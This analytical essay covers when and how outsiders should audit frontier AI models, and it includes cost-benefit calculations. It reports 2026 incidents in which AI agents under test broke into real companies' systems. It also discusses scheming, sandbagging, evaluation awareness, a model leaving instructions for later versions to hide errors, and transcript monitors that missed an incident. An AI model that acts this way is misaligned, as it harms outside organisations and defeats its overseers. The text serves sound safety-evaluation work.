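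Acemoglu and Lensman suggest a version of a regulatory sandbox that stages adoption by type of use. Sectors where the technology could do little damage may adopt it freely, while those where it could do the most must wait until a set date. A regulator could also make a trial release compulsory. A developer that intends to publish weights can host the model for a time as a first stage, since it can still withdraw a hosted model if something goes wrong.

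### When delay closes an option

Waiting can also have irreversible effects. The OECD chapter gives the example of climate policy, where acting early may waste money that can't be recovered, but waiting may allow irreversible warming. Similarly, a developer that stops to test a model may lose a contract to another company. A model that finds software flaws may be most useful to defenders before attackers have an equally good one.

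The test's cost *k* includes the revenue lost each week, but not the chance of losing the whole opportunity. At a prior of 2 per cent, testing is worth 78.6 and immediate release 60. Testing remains better unless the chance of losing the opportunity during the test exceeds about 23 per cent.

The limit depends heavily on the prior. With a prior of 1 per cent, the limit is only about 4 per cent, because the developer has little to gain from testing. With a prior of 5 per cent, it rises to about 97 per cent, because releasing the model untested is worth nothing on average. A developer that fears missing its chance therefore has good reason to skip the test only if it already has strong evidence that its model is safe.

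### Harm done during a test

A dangerous model may also do harm during testing. If it has a 10 per cent chance of causing the full loss of 1,900 then, the expected loss at a prior of 5 per cent is 9.5, and testing is worth 55 instead of 64.5. The actual reduction is slightly smaller, because an accident would also stop the release of some models that the test would otherwise have passed.

This risk narrows the testing range to between 0.9 and 13.3 per cent. The upper limit falls by more than five percentage points, while the lower one hardly moves. Testing reduces the overall risk if the developer would otherwise release a dangerous model, because the public would be exposed to it anyway, but it creates a new risk if the developer would otherwise hold the model.

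Auditors often test a version without safeguards, so a model that would be safe as released might still cause an accident during the test. The calculation so far leaves out this risk, because it counts testing accidents only from models that would be dangerous after release. If every model had a 1 per cent chance of causing a loss of 190 during testing, the expected loss would be 1.9, about the same as from a week's delay.

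### The accidents of 2026

The best-known accident of this kind, the attack on Hugging Face, happened during internal testing. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) explains that the company was testing several models' hacking skills. The main one was a research model that OpenAI did not intend to release, so keeping it from the public did not prevent the attack.

The agents broke into Hugging Face's systems between 10 and 13 July and obtained credentials and a limited amount of private data. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July. OpenAI noticed unusual activity on 19 July, traced the attack to its own agents the next day and disclosed this on 21 July. It then quarantined the research model's weights and delayed some training of its most advanced models.

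OpenAI had an earlier warning when its agents overloaded an internal service. It opened a security investigation on 5 July, rebuilt the service and resumed testing. In May, another team had seen an agent gain forbidden internet access and use an improvised message board, but the people leading the July response did not know the significance of that incident.

Other accidents happened in commissioned tests. The security firm Irregular ran hacking exercises for Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI in an environment that was accidentally connected to the internet. *Meta AI model hacks outside company during security test* (Hamit, 2026) describes the Meta and OpenAI cases, and TechRadar's *Google’s Gemini hacked three companies during Irregular AI ‘capture-the-flag’ testing* describes Google's.

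| Developer | Known dates of accidents | Consequences | Public disclosure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | January 2026, and others from April | Entered three organisations' systems in the first three known incidents; a fourth affected other outsiders | 30 July; the fourth in September |
| Google | May 2026 | Entered three companies' systems | September |
| OpenAI | Not given | Entered a real website with the same name as a fictional target | 4 August |
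| Meta | Not given | Exploited a weakness in an outside company's service | 5 August |

*One vendor, four AI labs, one issue, seven weeks apart* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Irregular attributes all these breaches to one issue. Irregular told the developers in late July, but they informed the public separately.

The most detailed account is Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), which describes a review of 141,006 test runs that the company began after the Hugging Face disclosure. In six runs, a model had broken into real systems. Claude Opus 4.7 reached a database containing several hundred rows of a company's live data. Claude Mythos 5 published malicious software that ran on 15 real systems, including one at a security company, whose infrastructure the model then entered. A research model entered another company's application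 but stopped when it concluded that the target was real.

Six runs in 141,006 is about one in 23,500, so an audit of 1,000 similar runs would have about a 4 per cent chance of an accident if the runs were independent. This is only a rough indication of the risk because four of the six involved attacks on the same company, so the runs weren't independent. The review had also missed some transcripts. In August, Anthropic discovered the January incident, which involved an early version of Opus 4.6.

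Some of these accidents went unnoticed for months. Anthropic found the January incident seven months later, and Google learned in late July about breaches that happened in May. Of the three organisations in Anthropic's first disclosure, the two it could reach had not detected the intrusions. An auditor that doesn't watch a test as it runs may therefore be unable to stop an accident or warn its victims.

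Anthropic initially regarded the accidents as closer to operational failures than to failures of the models' behaviour. In September, it concluded that the models had also been reckless and had tended to dismiss evidence that they were attacking real systems. In a simulation based on the Mythos 5 incident, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80 per cent of the time, while two newer models did so about 30 per cent of the time. Anthropic still believes that properly isolated environments would have prevented the original accidents.

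In another case, an outside tester deliberately connected the model to the internet. eSecurity Planet's *Anthropic Tightens Claude Security After Agents Access Live Systems* reports that Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions during a test by the UK AI Security Institute. The institute found no resulting real-world harm.

These cases support careful testing more than they count against external audits, since the Hugging Face attack involved no outside tester. But commissioning a test creates another place where safety precautions can fail. Anthropic attributes the open connection to a misunderstanding with Irregular and admits that its earlier security drive overlooked evaluations, especially those run by outsiders. The small number of specialist firms adds to the problem, because one faulty environment affected four leading developers.

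The known damage in these cases was far below the catastrophic loss in the running example, so assuming a 10 per cent chance of the full loss is much more pessimistic than they suggest. However, a similar failure could do more harm with a more capable model.

### Leaks, dangerous findings and legal duties

An auditor may also leak the model it is examining. If thieves steal the weights of a hosted model from an auditor, the developer can no longer withdraw it, and the loss if the model is dangerous rises from 190 to 1,900. With a 5 per cent prior probability that the model is dangerous, each percentage point in the probability of such a theft adds about 0.86 to the expected loss.

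Attackers already target auditors. METR (2026) reports that in March, attackers stole a key for using public models and used up a substantial amount of credit. In May, attackers probed its systems and tried unsuccessfully to reach internal data. METR believes they obtained no sensitive information in either incident, but it considered both near-misses and increased its spending on security.

An auditor can reduce this risk by working inside the developer's systems instead of taking sensitive material away. CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models* reports that Anthropic has given six METR employees company hardware, office space and access to internal tools. METR can publish its assessments without prior approval, apart from limited redactions of information such as customer data and some details of how the models work.

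The test results can be dangerous too. If a biological test produces a workable method for making a weapon, that method still exists even if the developer cancels the model's release. Before the test, the auditor and developer should agree on who may see the results and where to store them. They should also consider whether they can answer the audit's question without having the model complete the most dangerous steps.

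Depending on the law and its contracts, a developer that learns of a serious fault may also have to warn customers, inform a regulator or repair the product. A court may treat it more harshly if it knew about the fault and did nothing. A company may therefore prefer not to look for faults. These duties make testing more expensive for the company, but much of the added expense protects other people. The organisations that had not noticed Anthropic's models in their systems found out only because Anthropic looked for evidence and told them.

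### When to contain, postpone or forgo a test

If a model could harm outsiders during a test, the auditor should limit what it can reach and be ready to stop it. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) sets conditions for outsiders who test its unreleased models with reduced cyber safeguards. They should block internet access by default and check that it is blocked before every evaluation. They should also tell the model which targets and actions are allowed, confirm that the task has a solution, and monitor each run so they can end it if the model goes beyond those limits.

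Monitoring alone is not enough. Anthropic found that one set of monitors, which checks transcripts afterwards, would have missed the Mythos 5 incident because the model's reasoning led them to classify the environment as simulated. Its new live monitors caught the behaviour reliably, but a closed environment would still provide protection if they failed.

Containment can make a test less realistic and therefore less sensitive. In the running example, with a prior of 5 per cent, containment that eliminates a 10 per cent chance of the full loss is worth 9.5, as much as ten percentage points of sensitivity. It is therefore worthwhile if it reduces sensitivity by less than ten points.

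Postponing the test makes sense if the developer can soon make it safe and can still release the model afterwards. Anthropic stopped all its cyber evaluations on 23 July, and Reuters reported on 31 August that external testing had resumed after a pause of several weeks. In the example, each week of delay loses 1.9, so five weeks, which loses 9.5, is the longest delay worth accepting to eliminate the risk from a single test. A developer that will use the safer environment for many models can justify a longer pause. It should also find the cause of any accident before it resumes testing, which OpenAI failed to do in early July. It has to hold the model during the pause, because otherwise it would be releasing the model untested.

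A developer should forgo the test if it would hold the model back without one and cannot contain the model well enough during testing. At a prior of 15 per cent, the original test is worth 17.5, but a 10 per cent chance of the full loss during testing lowers its value to −11, so holding the model untested is better. The developer may still be able to use a safer audit, such as having outsiders review its existing results or test the model with its safeguards on. Anthropic says the safeguards on its released models would have blocked the behaviour in its first three incidents, but testing with safeguards on reveals less about what the model could do without them.

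A developer can also skip an audit if it can withdraw the model quickly and a staged release is likely to reveal any harm while it is small. This doesn't apply to published weights, which can't be withdrawn. At a prior of 5 per cent, even a test with a 10 per cent chance of the full loss is worth 55 to a developer that plans to publish, while publishing untested and holding the model back are each worth 0.

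## At what stage of development should the audit take place?

Until recently, outsiders often saw a model only shortly before its release. By then the developer has done most of the training, and its staff may already be using the model in their work. An audit can also take place before a large training run, on checkpoints (copies of the model saved during training), or before staff begin to use the model. An earlier audit lets the developer change more in response, but the auditor can learn less about the finished product.

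| Time of audit | What the auditor can learn | What the developer can still change | Harms already possible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before a large training run | Forecasts of the model's abilities; whether security is adequate | Whether and how to train the model | Theft of training methods |
| Intermediate checkpoints | Traits that appear during training; what the training rewards | Training data, tasks and rewards | Theft of weights; harm done by agents during training or tests |
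| Before internal use | What the model can do with an employee's permissions | Who may use it, with what permissions and monitoring | Theft of weights; harm done by agents during training or tests |
| Final version | How the product behaves with its safeguards on | Safeguards, customers and release date | All of the above, plus misuse by staff and harm from internal use |

If the main danger is misuse by customers, the developer should commission an audit of the final version, because customers don't have access to earlier versions. If the model could do serious harm inside the company, the developer also needs an earlier audit.

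### Harm before release

METR's *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment*, published in January 2025, argues that a powerful AI model can endanger the public as soon as it exists. Thieves may steal its weights, or employees may misuse it. The model may also act against its developer's intentions, for instance by sabotaging research or copying its weights to outside computers. Testing just before release comes too late to guard against these dangers, though it makes sense for cars, toys and medicines, whose main danger is to the customer.

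METR wants developers to test models for dangerous abilities before wide internal use at the latest, and to secure their weights before training more powerful models. This is because switching a model off stops misuse by customers or staff, but thieves can still take the weights for as long as the company stores them. METR would also keep tests before release, which it considers necessary but not sufficient.

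In the running example, suppose a dangerous model has a 10 per cent chance of causing the full loss of 1,900 while only staff are using it. With a 5 per cent prior that the model is dangerous, the expected loss from internal use is 9.5, and even a perfect test just before release would come too late to reduce it. Running the usual test before internal use would avoid 7.6 of that loss. The developer would have to weigh this against the cost of the test and the useful internal work that false alarms would prevent.

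The accidents of 2026 support METR's concern about models acting against their developers' intentions, though they are not evidence about theft or insider misuse. An audit before release would not have examined the main model in the Hugging Face attack, because OpenAI did not plan to release it. In July 2026, Marius Hobbhahn, the chief executive of Apollo Research, said that "external deployment is just no longer the important barrier for harm" (Axios, *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up*, 2026). His claim is too strong for misuse by criminals, who mostly cannot use a model before its release unless they steal it.

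An audit before internal use has to examine the conditions in which staff will use the model. Apollo Research warns that internal systems may have wider permissions than public ones, such as the ability to change company code and run commands, and that staff may start using them before anyone has fully assessed them. Testing the model in an ordinary chat window would miss much of this risk. The auditor also needs to check whether the company's monitoring would detect misbehaviour.

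In March 2026, METR, an outside evaluator, published an account of an exercise in which it attacked Anthropic's system for monitoring its internal agents. METR's review of Anthropic's sabotage report on Claude Opus 4.6 came out on 12 March, five weeks after the model's release. A review published that late can help with decisions about continued use and later models, but it can't help the public decide whether to trust the model at launch.

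### Before training

Before a training run, there is no new model to test, so an auditor can only forecast its abilities from earlier models and check whether the company is ready for it. *Declare and Justify* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) argues that developers should state and justify the assumptions behind such forecasts, for example that the test tasks are good substitutes for the real danger. The paper found that many of these assumptions could not be well justified.

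Scheming means covertly pursuing goals the developers did not intend. A note in Apollo Research's *Scheming research* reports that Apollo's tests for precursors of scheming had limited power to predict results on its fuller tests. A reassuring forecast from precursor tests is therefore weak evidence of safety.

Audits before a training run are more useful for checking security and agreeing on stopping rules. Under the safety frameworks that the Frontier Model Forum describes, a model that crosses a set capability level needs safeguards, and the developer must judge whether the remaining risk is acceptable before further training or release. If the developer and auditor agree on the capability levels before the run, the developer can't raise them after seeing a result it dislikes.

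### During training

Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (September 2026) argues that tests of the final checkpoint could not have caught failures such as the Hugging Face attack, which arose much earlier in development. It adds that many risks depend as much on a company's controls as on the model, and that final tests are harder to interpret when models can tell they are being tested.

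Apollo Research's *We need 3rd party Training-Run Assessments* (2026) explains why auditing an earlier checkpoint might reveal scheming that an audit of the final model would miss. A scheming model can evade a final test only if it is careful about when it misbehaves and its reasoning is too obscure for auditors to predict its behavior in other situations. A checkpoint from earlier in training may be less careful or easier to understand. Apollo Research thinks scheming is likely to be much easier to detect during training, but is very uncertain about this.

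Hobbhahn (2025), in *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, reports that models did more covert harm in tests when researchers suppressed their awareness of being tested. Auditing a checkpoint from before that awareness developed might therefore give a more accurate result. Traits can also appear partway through training. According to UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*, OpenAI found that during training, GPT-5.6 Sol began leaving instructions that advised its future versions to hide errors and unsafe behaviour from users.

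Testing checkpoints is the simplest way to look for such traits. The auditor can send a fixed set of tests for the developer to run, or question the checkpoints directly and ask follow-up questions. Inspecting the training data and rewards requires more sensitive access, but can show whether training rewarded the bad behaviour. This matters because a model that fakes cooperation in an artificial test is less worrying than one that training has repeatedly rewarded for doing so.

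An auditor can also review what the developer did about each warning sign. Suppose the developer sees alarming reasoning and trains the model on examples of more acceptable reasoning. Doing this once may be sensible, but a developer that repeats it until the alarming text disappears may have hidden the problem without fixing it. An auditor who tests only the final model can't distinguish this from a real fix.

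Another advantage of auditing during training is that it need not delay the release. In the running example, three months of auditing after training would cost 25 in delay, a quarter of what a safe model would earn. The same work done during training would cost little more than the fees and staff time.

Apollo Research intends to carry out such assessments itself, so it stands to benefit if its argument is accepted. Its claim about the Hugging Face attack is correct, but that doesn't show that an earlier audit would have prevented the attack. OpenAI already had its own warning signs before the attack and resumed testing anyway.

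Apollo Research's own assessments show how the version available to outsiders has varied.

| Model | Date | Version tested | Finding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | May 2025 | Early snapshot | More strategic deception than in any leading model it had studied before |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | September 2025 | Snapshot | Evidence of sandbagging and strong evaluation awareness |
| GPT-5.4 Thinking | March 2026 | Near-final checkpoint | Low rates of covert deception, sandbagging and sabotage |
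| GPT-5.5 | April 2026 | Representative final checkpoint, compared with earlier ones | No evidence of substantially higher risk from scheming than in comparison models |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | July 2026 | GPT-5.6 Sol, compared with pre-release checkpoints | No evidence of substantially higher risk from scheming than in comparison models |

Longer work inside a developer began only at the end of 2026. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a four-month project in which six of its staff will examine OpenAI's training, tests and internal use of models. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that METR will make two assessments focused on OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, the phase in which a model learns from rewards for its outputs. Goodfire will analyse models during training.

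OpenAI and Apollo Research disagree about how much of development these projects will cover. Infobae's *OpenAI y Apollo Research en disputa por el alcance de la auditoría* (2026) reports that in December, Apollo Research's head of research said OpenAI had interpreted the scope as only part of one model's training. OpenAI's research chief said this misrepresented the initial access and that Apollo Research could ask for more. If the scope is that narrow, even a favourable report will provide little evidence about other models or the rest of the same model's training.

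### How an early pass goes stale

The main objection to early audits is that the auditor tests a version the developer won't release. Further training can add skills or change behaviour. Apollo Research says its joint work with OpenAI showed that, during reinforcement learning, models can increasingly favour what they think the grader wants over what users ask for.

Suppose a checkpoint has a 5 per cent prior probability of being dangerous and passes the auditor's usual test. The probability of danger falls to 1.2 per cent. Assume that each further month of training has a 1 per cent chance of making a safe model dangerous and never makes a dangerous one safe. The developer can release the model based on the earlier pass, or pay 2 to repeat the test. The repeat misses any danger the first test missed, but it detects new dangers and raises false alarms at the usual rates.

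| Months since the test | Probability of danger | Value of release on the old pass | Value of repeating the test first |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.1% | 57.1 | 60.3 |
| 2 | 3.1% | 37.5 | 55.8 |
| 3 | 4.1% | 18.2 | 51.2 |
| 4 | 5.1% | −1.0 | 46.7 |
| 6 | 6.9% | −38.8 | 37.8 |

After four months, the probability of danger is back above the release threshold, so the old pass no longer justifies a release. After only one month, repeating the test is already slightly better than relying on the old pass, so a developer that waits four months has waited too long. At four months, a different test whose errors were independent of the first test's would be worth 64.3, compared with 46.7 for the repeat, because it could also catch dangers that the first test missed.

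An early warning can also become outdated. Apollo Research's finding about the early snapshot of Claude Opus 4 does not establish how deceptive the released model was, because the developer could still retrain it. For most faults, a good result on the final version should count for more than an earlier bad one. Scheming is an exception because the model may have learned to hide it, so the auditor needs to know what the developer changed between the two versions.

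### When an old result still applies

An old test result can still apply to an updated model if the update is unlikely to have changed what the test measured. For example, correcting a spelling error in the product's interface doesn't require a new biology test. But even a model whose weights haven't changed can perform differently in a new setting. OpenAI explains that the "harness", the software that lets a model use tools and keep track of a long task, can change key aspects of its performance. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research told NPR that it is very difficult to get results that are informative outside the specific settings of a test.

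UK AISI's *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*, written before 2025, lists changes that should prompt new tests, including performance beyond the previous state of the art, new tools such as web search, a longer context window (how much text a model can handle at once), and further training for a specialised field. Outsiders can also make an unchanged model more dangerous by discovering a new way around its safeguards or building better software for running agents.

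Removing a safeguard doesn't affect a measurement of the model's hacking skill made without safeguards, but it invalidates any conclusion that the product was safe because of its safeguards. Wider access may require a new decision even if every test result still holds. If it raised *L* from 1,900 to 10,000 while *B* stayed at 100, the release threshold would fall from 5 to 1 per cent, and a model with a 1.2 per cent chance of being dangerous would no longer qualify for release.

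A developer can reuse a result only if it knows exactly what the auditor tested. SC Media's *AI testing contracts need a retrospective right* gives the example of an evaluator that discovers three months later that it misconfigured a test. Without a record of the model version, tools and settings for each run, the evaluator can't tell which customers' results are wrong.

### Triggers or a fixed calendar?

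A developer can commission a new audit after a significant change or on a fixed schedule. In the example, suppose a model has just passed its test and the developer then gives it access to new tools, which have a 5 per cent chance of making a safe model dangerous. The probability of danger immediately rises to 6.1 per cent, above the release threshold, so an audit scheduled for six months later would come too late. If small updates added only 0.1 per cent a month, repeating the test would not be worth its cost until the eighth month, so monthly audits would be wasteful.

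Triggers have two weaknesses. The developer usually decides whether a change is large enough to count, and it has a reason to say no when a launch is near. It may also not know about a new attack method that outsiders have found. A fixed date covers both cases, so it is best to audit after any listed change and, if none occurs, by a set date. METR has already published one report organised by period, its *Frontier Risk Report* for February and March 2026.

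A serious incident should also trigger an audit, although by then the harm has happened. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that METR's proposed method for such investigations includes reading transcripts, interviewing employees and studying the training that might have encouraged the behaviour.

Not every trigger needs a full audit. UK AISI described three tiers of testing, in which a worrying result at one tier leads to the next. Automated tests take a few days, or one to two weeks including quality checks and a report. Standard tests add manual work and take another one to two weeks. The deepest tests use full teams of expert attackers and can take several weeks. Testing in tiers saves money when models change often, but if the automated tests miss a danger, the experts never get to examine it. The institute called it an open question how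 far results from a lighter tier can replace those from a deeper one. Until that is settled, a developer should run the deeper tests after any large change, even if the automated tests find nothing.

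## How should doubt about the auditor enter the decision?

The calculations so far assume that the auditor runs the test properly and reports what it finds. A developer that hires a small organisation in a new field can't be sure of either. The auditor may lack the skill to find a danger, or may find one and play it down to keep a client. The auditor's reliability, *r*, is the probability that it is both competent and candid, so that its result is informative.

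### What doubt costs

Suppose *r* is 0.5. If the auditor is reliable, its test has the usual sensitivity of 0.8 and specificity of 0.9. If it is unreliable, it passes every system. For a single audit, the developer needs only the average probabilities across these two cases. The auditor flags a dangerous system with probability 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4, and it passes a safe one with probability 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 1 = 0.95. Under the earlier formula, the audit is then worth 31.25 at a prior of 5 per cent, compared with 64.5 if the developer were sure the auditor was reliable.

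An *r* of 0.5 is not especially pessimistic. Suppose the auditor has an 80 per cent chance each of having the necessary skill, getting the access it needs, and reporting honestly. If these are independent, the chance of all three is 51 per cent.

At a prior of 10 per cent, the same doubt makes the audit worthless. After a pass, the probability of danger is still 6.6 per cent, which is above the release threshold, so the developer should hold the system whatever the result. If it released after a pass, it would lose 30.5 on average. The table assumes that the developer releases on a pass and holds on a flag.

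| Prior | Best option without an audit | Audit, *r* = 1 | Audit, *r* = 0.5 | Lowest *r* that justifies the audit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 80 (release) | 83.3 | 80.7 | 38% |
| 2% | 60 (release) | 78.6 | 68.3 | 10% |
| 5% | 0 (either) | 64.5 | 31.3 | 3% |
| 10% | 0 (hold) | 41 | −30.5 | 71% |
| 15% | 0 (hold) | 17.5 | −92.3 | 92% |

An unreliable auditor only wastes the cost of the audit if the developer would have released the system anyway, but a worthless pass can lead a developer that would have held the system to release something dangerous. A cautious developer therefore needs a much more trustworthy auditor than a confident one does. With *r* at 0.5, the lower limit of the testing range rises only from 0.8 to 0.9 per cent, but the upper limit falls from 18.7 to 7.5 per cent.

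These results depend on how the auditor fails. If an unreliable auditor flagged every system instead, perhaps because it feared blame for a disaster, the audit would be worth 19.5 at a prior of 10 per cent. At 2 per cent it would be worth 38.3, less than the 60 from releasing the system untested. An auditor that depends on its clients for income or access is more likely to err towards passing.

The averages also hold only if dangerous and safe systems are equally likely to get a good auditor. A developer with something to hide may look for a weak one. Suppose half of all audits are still reliable, but only 30 per cent of those on dangerous systems are. At a prior of 5 per cent, the value of an audit then falls from 31.25 to about 16. It therefore matters who chooses the auditor, even if nobody bribes or threatens anyone.

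### What a result reveals about the auditor

A result is evidence about the auditor as well as the system. The philosophers Luc Bovens and Stephan Hartmann analyse this problem in their 2003 book *Bayesian Epistemology*. In their basic model, a reliable source always reports the truth about a hypothesis. An unreliable source gives a favourable report with a fixed probability, *a*, whether the hypothesis is true or false. If *h* is the prior probability of the hypothesis, a favourable report changes both beliefs:

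- P(hypothesis true, given the report) = *h*[*r* + *a*(1 − *r*)] / [*hr* + *a*(1 − *r*)]
- P(source reliable, given the report) = *hr* / [*hr* + *a*(1 − *r*)]

Trust in the source rises if *h* is greater than *a* and falls if *h* is smaller. For instance, if a stranger reports something very improbable, we should find it a little more believable than before, but also trust the stranger less.

Even reliable auditors make mistakes, so the running example also needs error rates, but the reasoning is the same. At a prior of 5 per cent, a reliable auditor passes 86.5 per cent of systems and an unreliable one passes them all. A pass therefore lowers *r* from 0.5 to 0.46, and ten passes in a row would lower it to 0.19. A long record of passes may show that the auditor's clients are careful, but an auditor that never objects would have the same record.

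Doubt about the auditor weakens the evidence from a pass but not from a flag. The unreliable auditor in the example never raises a flag, so a flag proves that the auditor is reliable and raises the probability of danger to 29.6 per cent, the same as if the auditor had been known to be reliable from the start.

A developer who doubts the auditor might ask for a second test. After one pass, the probability of danger is 3.2 per cent. If the same auditor runs a different test and passes the system again, the probability falls only to 2.9 per cent, because an auditor that passes everything would pass the system both times. If the second pass comes instead from a separate auditor, whose reliability is independent of the first one's, the probability falls to 2.1 per cent. These figures assume that a reliable auditor's errors on the two tests are independent.

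Using a different auditor for the second audit is not always better. Bovens and Hartmann showed that two reports from one source can be stronger evidence than one report from each of two sources. Suppose an unreliable auditor passes only 30 per cent of systems, at random. Such an auditor would rarely give two passes, so two passes suggest that the auditor is competent, and *r* rises to about 0.9. They lower the probability of danger to 0.75 per cent, compared with 0.91 per cent for one pass from each of two auditors. In this example, a second auditor becomes the better choice once unreliable auditors pass more than about 42 per cent of systems. A developer worried mainly about auditors who approve too easily should therefore use a different one for the second audit.

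### Errors that auditors share

A separate auditor is less useful if it tends to make the same mistakes as the first. Suppose two auditors are both known to be reliable, but the second repeats the first's result in a share *q* of cases. If the developer holds the system when either auditor flags it, the second audit adds 6.65 × (1 − *q*) at a prior of 5 per cent. It costs 1.73 on average, because the developer pays for it only after a pass. The second audit is therefore worth buying unless *q* exceeds about 74 per cent. At a prior of 10 per cent, the limit is about 93 per cent.

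Besides using similar methods, auditors may depend on the same records. If a developer's logs leave out an incident, everyone who relies on those logs will miss it. The model may also mislead all of them in the same way. Krywko's *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* reports a study by Transluce, a non-profit research laboratory, which gave models the same tasks while varying who the user appeared to be. The models tended to answer more cautiously when the user appeared to work at an AI laboratory. The effects were small on average. But if outside auditors work on a developer's own systems, a model might mistake them all for employees, and several audits could then miss the same behaviour.

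Older models sometimes mentioned in their reasoning that they had recognised the user. Jacob Steinhardt, who leads Transluce, told Krywko that this isn't visible in newer ones. Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited around 30 AI companies, recommends sampling a model's behaviour when it doesn't think anyone is looking. Steinhardt objects that samples of ordinary use don't reveal new problems before they happen. This is an argument for combining the methods when there are two audits before a release, since records of internal use and deliberate tests are unlikely to fail for the same reasons.

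### Checking the auditor first

If the developer could learn whether an auditor was reliable before commissioning the audit, it would use only a reliable one. At a prior of 10 per cent, a reliable audit is worth 41 and holding the system is worth 0, so this knowledge is worth half of 41, or 20.5. At a prior of 5 per cent, it is worth only 1, the average saving from not paying an unreliable auditor. Checking the auditor is therefore most valuable to a developer that would otherwise hold the system.

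The developer can get most of this benefit by giving the auditor a model with a planted danger, like those in the experiments described earlier. A reliable auditor flags the danger 80 per cent of the time, and an unreliable one never does. If the auditor misses it, *r* falls to 17 per cent, which is too low to justify using that auditor at a prior of 10 per cent. If the auditor flags it, the developer can go ahead with the audit. One trial is worth 16.4 before subtracting its cost, and two independent trials are worth 19.7. The auditor must not be able to distinguish the trials from real work. Some trials should also use harmless models, because otherwise an auditor that flags everything would look reliable.

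An auditor's public disagreements with its clients provide weaker evidence. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models of 15 July was low, but says those models might plausibly have crossed the company's early warning threshold at the time. If a candid auditor would publish such a disagreement 60 per cent of the time and a captured one 20 per cent, the disagreement would raise *r* from 0.5 to 0.75. These percentages are invented, and a captured auditor might publish small criticisms to appear independent. A finding that stops a client's launch would be more convincing.

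### An experiment with pollution auditors

Auditors of the same ability can behave very differently under different incentives. The best evidence comes from Gujarat, India, where certain factories had to hire private auditors to measure their pollution and report to the state regulator. The factories chose and paid the auditors. The economists Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan tested a different arrangement over two years and published the results in 2013 in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*.

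They divided 473 factories at random into two groups, one of which kept the existing system. For the other group, they changed several features of the audits together:

- They assigned auditors to factories at random.
- They paid the auditors a fixed fee from a central pool.
- Technical staff revisited a random sample of factories and repeated the auditors' measurements, a procedure known as back-checking.
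- In the second year, the auditors' pay also depended on how accurate their reports were.

Under the old system, auditors tended to report pollution just below the legal limit when the true level was often well above it. For particulate matter, they reported that 7 per cent of factories broke the limit, while the true figure was 59 per cent. They therefore reported at most about 12 per cent of the factories in violation. An auditor with the running example's sensitivity of 0.8 would match that rate if it audited properly 15 per cent of the time and otherwise passed everyone.

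The new arrangement made auditors about 80 per cent less likely to report falsely that a factory complied. Some auditors worked in both groups at the same time, and they reported more truthfully under the new arrangement. This suggests that the incentives caused the difference, rather than the selection of better auditors. Pollution from factories under the new arrangement also fell, by about 0.21 standard deviations (a standard deviation measures how much readings typically vary). The worst polluters accounted for most of the reduction.

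The experiment is strong evidence that an auditor's reliability depends on who chooses, pays and checks it. It does not show how much each change contributed, because the researchers introduced them together. An AI developer that copied only the central payment might get much less of the benefit.

The results also may not carry over to AI. The auditors in Gujarat knew how to measure smoke and waste water, so the main problem was honesty. AI auditors may be honest and still miss a danger, and paying them differently won't give them a better test. Back-checking is also easier when a second team can take the same reading from the same chimney. The nearest equivalents for AI are planting dangers for auditors to find and repeating their tests, but a second team could repeat the first team's mistake.

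Random assignment requires several auditors who could each do the job. The field has only a few hundred specialists, and fewer in each subject, so there may be only one or two suitable teams for a biological test. The developer would also have to trust whichever team it got with its secrets. Finally, the Gujarat factories reduced their pollution because a regulator received the reports and could punish them, so an honest report that nobody has to act on would probably achieve less.

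### Six days at OpenAI

Honest auditors can also lack the time to reach a reliable conclusion. After the July attack on Hugging Face, two METR employees and a researcher from Redwood Research, another non-profit, investigated what OpenAI's agents had done. Mother Jones reports that they first had two days on site and that OpenAI later invited them back twice, for a total of six days. That is at most 18 person-days on site.

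The investigators had too much material to read themselves. They acknowledged in their report that they had to delegate much of the analysis to AI agents, which have much worse judgement and are much less reliable than human researchers. One of the investigators, Ryan Greenblatt, wrote that the agents' output was often wrong, overconfident or hard to understand, and often missed key details. After publication, a member of the team also admitted that the team lacked good ways to understand the aims and activity of many AI agents working together.

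These limits weaken any conclusion that the agents did *not* do something, since an AI assistant may have overlooked it. They matter less for events the investigators could confirm in the transcripts. The reviewers disclosed the limits, which helps readers decide how far to trust the report but can't replace the missing work.

An auditor that uses AI agents should test them, for example by hiding known incidents in a set of transcripts and counting how many the agents find. Otherwise the auditor's competence is weak evidence of the audit's quality. If several auditors use the same model to read transcripts, they may all miss the same problems.

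### Auditors inside the company

Since October 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI have announced longer arrangements with embedded evaluators, outsiders who work inside a developer with nearly the same access as an employee. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) warns that such work may achieve little if evaluators lack access or resources, or if their findings have little influence on development decisions.

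Before either company had announced its terms, the signatories of the AI Evaluator Forum's open letter of 18 September set out five minimum conditions. Under these conditions, evaluators should:

- be independent of the developer and keep full editorial control;
- come from several organisations with different expertise, and be free to report where they disagree;
- be open about their methods, findings, access and terms, and be able to speak directly to the company's board;
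- have protection from retaliation, including lawsuits and loss of funding;
- have the same access as the developer's own senior risk assessors, except to sensitive data about customers and other third parties.

Anthropic announced its terms with METR on 15 October. Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026) reports that Anthropic staff can share information with METR's six-person team as they would with a colleague working on the same risks. Anthropic compares the arrangement to bank supervision, in which examiners work permanently inside the largest banks.

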